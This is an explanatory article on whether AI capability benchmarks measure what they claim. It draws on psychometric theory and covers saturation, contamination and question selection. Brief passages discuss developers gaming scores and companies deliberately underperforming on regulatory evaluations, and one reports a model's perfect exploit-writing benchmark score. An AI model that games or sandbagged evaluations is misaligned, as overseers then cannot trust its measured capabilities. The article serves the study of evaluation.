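# Benchmark validity: whether AI capability tests measure what they claim, and how puzzle tests compare with industry benchmarks

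## What a benchmark is and how its score is used

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Most of today's benchmarks test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A tester gives the model every task in the set, marks the answers and usually combines the marks into a single percentage. People mainly use this score as evidence for a claim about what the model can do, such as that it reasons well or could take over part of an accountant's work. Validity is the extent to which the score supports that claim.

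Benchmarks began as a way for buyers to compare computer hardware, according to *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA paid for a standard test of speech-to-text systems. Researchers could then try an idea, see whether the score changed, and try again, which is how much of AI research still works.

### From one question to a percentage

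*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. The solver has to work out how many each person gets. Four batches of 24 make 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6. The problem and its answer together make one *item*.

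GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, according to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks. An ability like this, which testers cannot observe directly and have to infer from answers, is called a *construct*. The cookie problem also requires the solver to interpret the clumsy phrase about batches, know that a dozen is 12, and divide correctly. A wrong answer could come from a failure in any of these.

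The items came from paid contractors. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), some wrote problems and others solved them, and a problem was included only if the two answers matched. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems still contained a serious error.

To run the test, a piece of software sends the model a *prompt*, the text it is to respond to, and collects the reply. This software is the *harness*. It sets the instructions, the tools, the memory and the limits, and such choices can move a score a great deal. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator. They also found that a model which wrote out its working before answering solved 20.6% of the problems, while a model of the same size, trained to give only the final number, solved 5.2%. (That difference came from training, but a harness that leaves no room for written working could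 plausibly do similar damage.)

The next part of a benchmark is the *grader*, which determines whether each answer is right. For GSM8K it is a program that compares the model's final number with the answer key. It doesn't check the working, so a model that makes two mistakes that cancel out still gets the mark. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions do reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. The *metric* then turns the marks into a score. Cobbe and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems for testing and left the rest for training, so a model that gets 800 of the 1,000 right scores 80%.

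Whether 80% is a good score depends on how others did on the same test. A *human baseline* is the performance of a described group of people on the same items. When OpenAI announced GSM8K, it reported that a small sample of 9- to 12-year-olds had scored 60% and its own best system 55%. The GSM8K paper, however, says a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. A model that scores 80% therefore does better than the sampled children but worse than the paper expects of a bright middle-school student.

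GSM8K has no *held-out set*, which is a set of items that a benchmark's makers keep from the public and from developers. OpenAI published all the problems with their answers, including the test problems, so later models may have seen them in training. Bean and colleagues recommend adding a held-out set. Without one, Zhang, Da and colleagues had to commission new problems in the same style to check whether high scores reflected reasoning or prior exposure (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

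### Four common kinds of benchmark

GSM8K is an exam-style benchmark. Such benchmarks consist of short problems with known answers, often multiple choice. Some of the questions come from human exams, and others imitate them. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Exam questions are easy to mark, which helps explain why 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed score answers at least partly by exact match with an answer key.

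In software repair benchmarks, of which SWE-bench is the best known, the model receives the code of a real program and a description of a bug, then edits the code to fix it. The grader runs a set of tests that the model has not seen. Some failed before the edit and should now pass. Others passed before and should still pass, to check that the edit broke nothing else. Any edit that passes all these tests counts as correct, even if it is very different from the developers' own fix.

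Much office work has no answer key, so benchmark makers use expert judges. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, supplied by people with an average of 14 years of experience. A task takes such a person about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts ranked a model's document or spreadsheet against a professional's without being told which was which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, so 50% doesn't mean, as it would on an exam, that the model got half the answers right. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time. The tasks are also more self-contained than real office work, because the prompt contains all the context and the model can't ask questions partway through.

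Puzzle tests, by contrast, avoid testing knowledge. In the early versions of ARC-AGI, the most prominent example, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A child can understand the task. The designers want problems that nobody could have prepared for.

### Where the line runs between puzzle tests and industry benchmarks

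A *puzzle test* is a benchmark of made-up problems that need little knowledge and that its makers intend to be new to the test taker. An *industry benchmark* is an established public benchmark, usually with items from exams or professional work, that developers report when they release models. The categories can overlap because the first depends on what is in the test and the second depends partly on who reports its scores. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, includes scores on three versions of ARC-AGI alongside coding and science results. A benchmark that fits both categories should be classified by the content of its items, so ARC-AGI is still a puzzle test.

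Competition mathematics belongs with the industry benchmarks because contestants spend years learning the techniques and the problems become public after the contest. It resembles a puzzle test in that the setters invent new problems every year, so no contestant has seen them before. Contest rules also affect what the problems test. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME, an American school contest, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

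Humanity's Last Exam has features of both puzzle tests and industry benchmarks. Specialists wrote its questions for AI models, and no student had ever sat it. Its problems were written to be new, like those in a puzzle test, but answering them takes deep specialist knowledge, as it does in an industry benchmark.

Chess needs no knowledge beyond its rules and takes place in an invented world, but it is not new to a language model, because the public record contains centuries of games and commentary. A game invented this week, with rules the player has to discover, would qualify as a puzzle test. Novelty depends as much on what the test taker has encountered before as on the test itself, so a puzzle can stop being novel even if none of its items change.

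### One score, five readers

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. People interpret this score very differently.

Developers use the score at release to show that a new model is better than the old one. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5%. Developers also choose the test conditions. OpenAI's table gives each model's best score across all effort levels, and the footnotes describe adjustments to the harness or the instructions on some tests.

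A safety framework is a company's own rules for handling dangerous abilities, and the people who apply it want to know whether the model has crossed a line. OpenAI defines "Critical" cyber capability by two conditions rather than a score, and meeting either is enough. The model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. A perfect score on a test of *known* flaws doesn't establish either. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level (*Safety overview*, 2026), but it also had experts test the model on hardened browsers and operating systems. In the security company Irregular's test on real software and hardware, the same model left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

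A buyer has yet another problem. OpenAI ran ExploitBench without the safeguards that customers get, and at launch the version on sale refused to write demonstration attacks. The 100% described a system that an ordinary customer could not use. Buyers seem to know that scores have limits. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy in 2024, and found that a low score ruled a model out more often than a high score ruled one in. In product and policy work, people wanted to know whether the better model was good enough, and for that they ran tests of their own. (Nineteen interviews can't say how common this is. But Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also mentions customers running their own tests before a release.)

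Regulators may treat a high score as a reason to impose extra duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, part of the EU's law on AI, lists "indicators and benchmarks" among the means of deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed combining scores from a varied set of benchmarks into one measure and comparing it with a threshold based on a reference model. They included measures against companies that underperform on purpose, because a company might want a lower score for the regulator even if it wants the highest possible score for its announcement.

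Finally, forecasters treat a score as one point in a trend. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* called the progress "surprisingly slow". Accurate forecasts of scores also don't guarantee accurate forecasts of their consequences. In a wider survey, forecasters were about right on 2025 benchmarks but underestimated the growth of AI revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. ExploitBench's 100% is close to useless for forecasting because the score can't rise any further.

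### Saturation and replacement

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. GSM8K has become saturated. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results that a model trained with their simpler method would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 80%, about 57,000 times as many as their largest model had. Better methods have since reached that score with smaller models, and some developers now leave GSM8K out of their announcements because its scores are so uninformative.

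In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure how saturated a benchmark is. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap, which is the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. If the result is *R*, their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. By this measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

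In OpenAI's Astra table, the top five models score between 93.7% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a gap of four or five questions. Akhtar and colleagues compute the error using the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. For these scores, their method gives an error of 8.3 points and a saturation index of 0.93, which is "very high". With the actual number of questions, the error is 2.2 points and the index is only 0.34, or "moderate", although the gap could still be due to chance. Akhtar and colleagues report that switching to the actual number left only 18.3% of their benchmarks in the same band but hardly changed the ranking from most to least saturated. The ranking is therefore trustworthy, but the count of 29 depends heavily on how the error is computed. The index can also be high when models cluster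 well below full marks, even though the test still has room for higher scores.

Akhtar and colleagues write that if a saturated test was valid, the task counts as solved. OpenAI was concerned about validity on ExploitBench because Astra might have seen the older flaws in training, so it built a second version using flaws from the preceding three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version. The drop may be due to prior exposure, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

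Once the top models reach a test's ceiling, their scores can't show which one is ahead or whether the next model is better, so researchers write a harder test. Benchmarks turn over quickly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the July newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports that the group added 22 benchmarks in two months to the set it tracks.

A benchmark score of 80% supports the claim that a model can do a job only if several conditions hold. Suppose a bakery wants a model that solved 800 of GSM8K's 1,000 test problems to handle its orders. The answer key must be right, and the grader must apply it properly. The model must have worked out the answers instead of remembering them, and its developers must not have drilled it in the style of the test at the expense of everything else. The bakery's orders must also be hard in the same ways as the problems, which they may not be, because customers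 leave things out and change their minds. The pattern of the 200 wrong answers matters too. A second check might catch most such errors if they are scattered at random, but if they all involve fractions, the model will keep making mistakes on orders that involve fractions, such as half a dozen.

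## Construct validity: from a score to an ability

Psychologists had the bakery's problem long before language models existed. A clinic can't observe a patient's anxiety directly, so it uses a questionnaire and must decide what the score means. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct, which in this case is anxiety. Psychologists have argued for seventy years about what evidence is needed, and much of that argument applies to AI benchmarks.

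### What makes a test valid

A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term *construct validity* in the early 1950s, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the reasoning behind it. Testers had often checked a test against a *criterion*, an outside measure they already trusted. Anxiety has no such measure, because a psychiatrist's rating is also fallible and may be less accurate than the test.

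Cronbach and Meehl's solution was to define a construct by the laws that connect it to other things. For example, anxious people should sweat more under threat and seem tense to their friends. The system of such laws is called a *nomological network*, and at least some of the laws must involve observable things.

In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an anxiety test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) The test may measure anxiety, but it could instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students have more to lose. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition should correlate with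 career aims, so that explanation looks wrong. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because if two tests don't agree as the theory predicts, the fault may lie in either test or in the theory, and the correlation alone can't show which.

Validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. Cronbach had put forward this view by 1971, and Messick developed it in 1989 and restated it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). For example, a wordy chemistry exam may measure chemistry in fluent readers but mostly reading in everyone else. Messick describes two main threats to validity. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test is too narrow and leaves out part of the ability. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores depend partly on something else, which can make the test too hard for some people, as with the wordy exam, or too easy, as with a reading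 passage that some pupils already know.

Testers who accepted all this still didn't know which evidence to collect, so they tended to collect whatever was convenient. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, likens this to travelling fast without knowing where you are or which way you are heading. Kane proposes writing down every inference and assumption between the score and the conclusion, then testing the most doubtful ones first.

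*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this definition, a thermometer is valid because heat exists and makes mercury expand. The paper therefore argues that researchers should study how the attribute produces the score rather than how it correlates with other attributes.

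Applying these accounts to the same model can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a model's maths scores fit every prediction of a theory of mathematical reasoning, but engineers find only a large collection of unrelated tricks inside the model. Cronbach and Meehl could still read the scores as a measure of mathematical reasoning, because they define the construct by the theory's network of relationships. Borsboom and colleagues would have to reject that reading, because the model would have no such ability for the scores to measure. Messick and Kane would first ask what someone wanted to conclude from the scores, which might justify using the model to check homework but not the claim that it has a general faculty for mathematics.

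They also disagree about whether validity comes in degrees. Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to state *how* valid a test is, but under the 2004 definition the attribute either exists and causes the scores or it doesn't. Shepard (2016) replies that simplicity doesn't guarantee good science, and takes Borsboom and colleagues' main demand to be for a theory of how test takers arrive at their answers. The two sides are closer on that point than their definitions suggest, since Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching people work through a test, and Messick thinks studying the process behind the answers may be the most illuminating evidence of all.

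Messick also counts the social consequences of using a score as part of its validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this puts two incompatible concerns under one word: what a score means and whether its use is justified. Separating them is useful for benchmarks. Testers can judge whether ExploitBench measures hacking ability, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model that scores 100% also has to weigh the drawbacks of the restriction.

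### Kinds of validity

A test has *face validity* if it looks as though it measures the right thing, which is weak evidence that it does. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of hotness. People first trusted it because it roughly matched what they felt by touch. It then proved more regular than touch, and physicists eventually explained why. People now trust a thermometer over their own hand when the two differ.

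*Content validity* means that a test's items are a fair sample of everything the tester cares about. A spelling test has content validity if the teacher draws 50 words at random from the 2,000 that pupils are supposed to know.

*Criterion validity* is agreement between test scores and an outside measure that the tester accepts. A multiple-choice spelling test can replace dictation if the same pupils do well on both. When the outside measure comes later, the agreement is called *predictive validity*. An employer with no interest in whether applicants can arrange blocks will still use a block test if the scores predict how well people do the job.

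*Convergent validity* means that tests of the same construct agree, as the anxiety test did with the existing anxiety scale. *Discriminant validity* means that tests of different constructs agree less, as the anxiety test did with measures of career aims. Cronbach and Meehl show how to combine the two. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, but a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of the differences in scores that two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the differences on the creativity test are unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 36% of the differences reflect creativity. The share that reflects creativity is therefore between 36% and 84%.

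*Reliability* is consistency: a reliable test gives about the same result when nothing relevant has changed. A model that has memorised GSM8K's answer key will score 100% every time. The score is perfectly reliable but says nothing about reasoning. (The reverse problem also matters. A score that jumps 20 points between identical runs can't support a precise claim about anything.)

### Seven premises

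Following Kane's advice, the argument from a benchmark score to an ability can be written out like this:

1. The tester has defined the construct.
2. The items represent it.
3. The marks are right, and precise enough for the claim.
4. The model had not met the answers before.
5. Nobody selected or gamed the score.
6. The score reflects this ability and not another.
7. The ability carries over to new conditions.

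Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 95% of GSM8K's test problems and concludes, "This model reasons mathematically."

The first problem is defining mathematical reasoning, which could mean working through several steps of arithmetic or finding and checking proofs. Cronbach and Meehl warn that if one psychologist counts only open assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince one and not the other. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) finds that researchers throughout machine learning seem to go straight from a vague concept to a test without writing down a definition. Suppose the developer picks the modest meaning, which is solving unfamiliar problems through several steps of arithmetic.

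GSM8K's items cover only part of that ability. They are all grade-school problems with numerical answers, so the claim should include the word "grade-school". If the developer had meant the ability to write proofs, the benchmark would have covered almost none of it.

The scoring is probably accurate enough. Faulty problems (under 2% of the benchmark, by its makers' estimate) could explain at most about two of the five percentage points that the model lost. That hardly affects the claim that the model usually succeeds, though it would matter in a comparison with a model that scored 96%. For a claim about reasoning, it is a more serious problem that the grading doesn't take the model's working into account. If the grader is itself a model, testers have to validate the grader too. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) does this for a system in which one model judges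 another on nine dimensions, arguing that a sound construct doesn't guarantee a working instrument.

The argument is weakest on prior exposure, because GSM8K's answers are public and a model that remembers the answer 6 looks the same as one that calculates it. Messick's example of a familiar reading passage has the same problem. The developer would need to test the model on new problems.

The developer may also have tried ten prompts and published the best result, or trained the model on thousands of similar problems. Such training can be legitimate. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Gulliksen's rule that if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if coaching improves only the score, the test is a poor one. The equivalent check for the model is whether it also got better at mathematics that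 doesn't look like GSM8K.

The score could also partly reflect a different ability, such as understanding the cookie problem's clumsy wording. Human tests have the same problem. A US Navy aptitude test of relative movement turned out to involve both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. If GSM8K measures mathematics, scores on it should correlate more strongly with scores on other maths tests than with scores on, say, history tests.

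Finally, the ability has to hold when conditions change. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites several studies in which paraphrasing questions, or just changing the names in arithmetic problems, changed scores drastically. Those studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be more consistent, but the developer can't assume they are.

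With fresh problems and a few rewordings, the developer could probably defend the claim that its model usually solves unfamiliar grade-school word problems. The model may also reason mathematically, but this score can't establish that.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the seven premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 48% sure that all seven hold (0.9<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.48). This figure is only a rough illustration, because the premises aren't independent in practice. A developer who games one part of a test may well game another. If a premise is false, the score is no longer good evidence that the model has the ability, though the model may still have it. Smaller claims need fewer premises. For example, the claim that a model beat its predecessor on GSM8K requires correct marks and fair reporting, but no definition of mathematical reasoning.

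### How the idea came into AI

The early government-funded benchmarks largely avoided this problem because they tested the job itself. Speech recognition systems, for example, were tested on turning speech into text, so the main worry was whether the recordings resembled real ones. Later benchmarks claimed much more. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, claimed the most comprehensive coverage of the image world, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, has "General Language Understanding" in its name.

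*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares these benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. The paper argues that benchmark makers similarly collect whatever data is easy to get, without a theory of the ability they want to measure, and that a finite dataset can't represent a general ability anyway.

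The first of these criticisms is the stronger one, because a finite sample can represent something much larger. A poll of 1,000 people can represent a country because the pollster knows roughly who lives there and can draw from all of them. Nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, so nobody can draw a fair sample from it. Raji and colleagues also allow that GLUE tests something more specific, whether knowledge of a language learned on one task helps with another. That claim is much easier to defend than one about language understanding in general.

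Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the claim instead of the benchmark. They object to citing performance on graduate-level exam questions as evidence of general reasoning, and offer a structured way to check whether evidence supports a claim. Stanford HAI's guide to the framework for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI*, uses the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example. Solving a set of olympiad problems is evidence that a model can solve problems of that kind. Expert-level mathematical reasoning also takes adaptability, common sense and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. A model may have all of these, but showing that it does requires other evidence.

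This is close to Kane's approach and has the same limitation. It requires the evidence to match the claim, but it doesn't define "reasoning". In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that AI researchers should therefore return to Cronbach and Meehl. Freiesleben also rejects Borsboom's account for now, because it requires evidence that reasoning exists inside a model. Researchers studying models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole.

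Freiesleben wants researchers to draw the network before they write any questions, and suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. One narrow task is to continue a sequence such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 (the answer is 21). Researchers would build a benchmark for each task and take a weighted average as the reasoning score. They would then check whether this score correlates with working memory, as the theory predicts, and not with emotional intelligence. If the results don't fit, either the benchmarks or the theory must change. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would not fit the theory.

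Freiesleben would usually blame the benchmarks first because they are so immature. That is sensible now, but if it became a permanent rule, it would protect the theory from any evidence against it.

Borsboom makes a bigger objection, that the networks psychologists have are too loose to pick out a single attribute. Freiesleben answers that networks for AI could be much denser, because it's easy to run dozens of benchmarks on the same model but hard to get the same people to sit dozens of tests. Kearns is similarly hopeful that many imperfect maths benchmarks can give a good joint estimate, by the law of large numbers. This works only if their errors differ. If the answers to all of them have leaked into the training data, the average will be too high. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct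 validity with such networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) likewise describes construct validity as neglected in AI evaluation.

### When a machine sits a human exam

The main objection to giving human exams to AI systems is that abilities that usually come together in people may not come together in a machine. An exam can be short because people who have the abilities it tests usually have others that it doesn't test. For example, a child who can multiply two six-digit numbers in her head is probably good at mathematics, but that inference depends on facts about children. A pocket calculator can do the same multiplication, and this isn't evidence that it would be good at geometry. Cronbach and Meehl even define a construct as a postulated attribute "of people".

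Training data may also include items from standard psychological tests, as Freiesleben notes, so a well-validated IQ test can become a memory test when a model takes it.

How much damage this does depends on how people use the exam. Cronbach and Meehl mention an older distinction between tests as *samples* and tests as *signs*. If a law firm has a model translate 200 contracts drawn at random from its files, the test is a sample of the work. The firm can rely on the result if new contracts are of the same kind and the marker is competent, whether or not the model's other abilities resemble a translator's. A bar exam is mostly a sign. It provides little direct evidence that someone can interview a frightened client, but examiners rely on the fact that people who pass can usually learn to do that. Someone has to check whether the same is true of a model.

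Messick treats whether a score keeps its meaning from one group to another as an empirical question. Machines are an unusually different group, so researchers can't assume that a human exam is still valid for them, but they can establish its validity again. The strong form of the objection, that human exams automatically lose their validity when a machine sits them, therefore goes too far.

Freiesleben nevertheless starts from human theories because people who hear that a model "reasons" will understand the word as they would for a person, and expect the model to have the related abilities. A test should therefore measure what people will take the word to mean. This is a good argument for testing the related abilities, but it doesn't show that models have them. If models lack them, "reasoning" may be a misleading word for what the benchmark measures.

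### If only prediction matters

A practical reader may feel that if benchmark scores predict which models will do a job well, it hardly matters what the scores measure or whether "reasoning" exists. Cronbach and Meehl report that the psychologist Anne Anastasi held a similar view before 1955. She argued that testers can validate a test only against a specific criterion, and that claiming it measures anything more is "pure speculation".

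For a narrow and stable job, this is nearly right. The bakery could run several models on a month of old orders, count the mistakes and choose the best one without any theory of mathematical reasoning. Freiesleben also says that someone who picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning scores should check that those scores correlate with skill at tax forms.

But the criterion can be faulty too. GDPval's expert judges often disagreed with one another, so a benchmark could predict their verdicts well and still be a poor guide to which document is better. Cronbach and Meehl reply to Anastasi that an inference from a whole pattern of correlations is more than speculation. Two other psychologists, Spiker and McCandless, wanted to replace validation with a record of what each test predicts. Cronbach and Meehl object that people need predictions for situations in which nobody has yet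 measured a correlation. A counsellor, for example, uses a general idea such as anxiety to guess how a client will cope with something new. AI users constantly need such predictions, because both the models and the jobs people give them keep changing.

A correlation can also disappear. Suppose that last year's models with higher scores on a coding benchmark also did better work at software companies. A developer then trains its next model on close copies of the benchmark's problems. The score rises by 20 points but the model's work does not improve, and a company that relied on the old correlation buys the wrong model. The company could have foreseen this only by knowing why the scores had predicted good work.

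## How test questions are chosen and tried out

Whether a benchmark score predicts good work depends largely on decisions its makers take before they test any model. Suppose the bakery gives up on GSM8K and builds its own benchmark for handling orders. It has to define the ability it wants to measure, decide which kinds of orders to cover, choose a sample of them, write or collect the questions, remove the bad ones, try the rest on people, and choose a metric.

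Much of the evidence on how benchmark makers handle these steps comes from a review by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with a small language model. Of these, 29 expert reviewers kept 445. Usually one reviewer coded each paper. A second reviewer also coded 46 of the papers, and agreement between reviewers averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a question with two possible answers, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The review's percentages are therefore useful as rough estimates, but a difference of a few points between two of them means little.

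### Defining the ability and marking out the tasks

Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% had a definition of what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. A contested definition does little harm if the makers state it, because readers can then disagree with it. The usual mistake is to leave a broad word such as "reasoning" undefined. Bean and colleagues suggest also saying what the word excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning.

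The bakery might define handling an order as working out the price, or it might also include noticing that the customer forgot to give a date. If it wants to test both, it should score them separately. With a single score, it might not see that a model is excellent at working out prices but very bad at noticing missing dates.

The bakery then has to list what the ability covers, such as emails, phone calls, wedding cakes and the Christmas rush. The most common mistake benchmark makers make at this step is replacing the real job with a tidier one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query, while 40.7% used at least some invented tasks, such as made-up conversations followed by questions about what each speaker believes. Puzzle tests consist entirely of invented tasks. Such tasks can isolate a skill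 that real work mixes with others, but their makers need separate evidence that success carries over to real situations.

### Choosing a sample

*Convenience sampling* means taking whatever items are easy to get. If the bakery builds its test in June from its last 200 emails, the test will contain no Christmas orders. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied on convenience sampling to some extent, and it is probably the most common way that sampling damages validity. The damage is hard to undo, because even a random sample of a convenient source represents the source rather than the ability being tested. For example, problems picked at random from AIME, a school contest that doesn't allow calculators, would still have easy arithmetic.

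Makers can also sample by rule, keeping every item that meets a stated condition, such as every order above £50. Bean and colleagues found this in 46.2% of benchmarks. A rule makes the selection repeatable, but people forget what it left out. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, audited ten widely used benchmarks for recommendation, search and databases of linked facts. Seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the population they drew on, and five had restrictions that their documentation didn't fully describe. One citation benchmark, for instance, tests a 2019 paper only if it cites at least six others in the dataset. When Li put the missing entries back into one benchmark, though, only one of 15 pairs of models swapped places on the main metric.

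*Random sampling* gives every item in the task space a known chance of selection, which requires a list of the items. The bakery can use last year's orders as its list. It could also sort them into types and draw some from each (*stratified* sampling), so that rare but important orders are included. No such list exists for reasoning or language understanding, which partly explains why only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling. The most common approach, used in 55.2%, was to define a task space and pick items from it by judgement.

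### Writing and screening the items

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that each source of test questions has its own bias. Questions from real users reflect what those users think the product can do. Experts tend to write about problems their field already studies, and crowd workers given simple instructions produce many repetitive, easy cases.

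Benchmark makers now also use language models to write items, and 31.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed contained some. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), AI agents built software tasks, and three engineers rated a sample of 30, judging 15 good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor. The automatic grader gave clearly wrong verdicts only when it penalised a model for missing details that the task never specified. Human writers can easily leave out necessary details too. The project's automatic checks can't catch an omission that lowers every model's pass rate equally, so someone has to read the task and check that the instructions are sufficient.

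Screening should remove questions that are unclear, wrong or off-topic. Many benchmark makers also remove questions that are too easy for current models, which changes what a score means more than any other screening choice.

### Keeping the questions that models fail

In *adversarial filtering*, test makers try candidate questions on existing models and keep the ones the models get wrong. This is appealing when benchmarks saturate quickly, because the new test is sure to be hard, at least at first. Bowman and Dahl object that the filter can leave whole skills untested because current models already have them. Similarly, a driving test made up only of the manoeuvres that last year's learners failed might not check whether drivers stop at red lights.

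The best-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), for which nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions in return for prizes of $500 or $5,000 and a share of the authorship. The organisers first tried each question on several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. A question passed if every model got it wrong, except that one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers. The public test has 2,500 questions.

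At release, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues write that such low scores are "partially by design". The filter had removed questions that the models handled well, so GPT-4o's score understates the share it could answer of all the questions that specialists think up.

Models score above zero on questions they failed during selection partly because they don't answer consistently. For example, a steady model and an erratic one might each solve 200 of 1,000 candidate questions. The steady model always solves the same 200, while the erratic model has a one-in-five chance on every question. If the makers build a separate test from each model's failures and run the model again, the steady model scores 0% and the erratic one about 20%, although they did equally well on the original 1,000. Phan and colleagues therefore warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of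 progress.

A model that wasn't used to filter the questions also has an advantage. OpenAI's o3-mini, which wasn't used in the filter, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, while o1, which was used, scored 7.8%. o3-mini may well be better at these subjects, but some of the gap could come from the filter.

Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong answer keys, because models fail those too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could certify only 668 of the exam's 2,500 questions without changes.

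Li calculated how much a model's score drops when its answers help decide which questions a benchmark keeps. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, and its makers removed questions that more than four models on a panel of eight answered correctly. One model's answer changes the outcome only when exactly four of the other seven are correct, in which case the question is removed only if that model also gets it right. If the same answers are used for filtering and scoring, including a model on the panel can therefore never raise its score. In simulated panels of eight, inclusion lowered a model's score by 6.5 points on MMLU and 4.1 on a coding benchmark. With 64 models on the MMLU panel, the drop shrank to 1.0 point.

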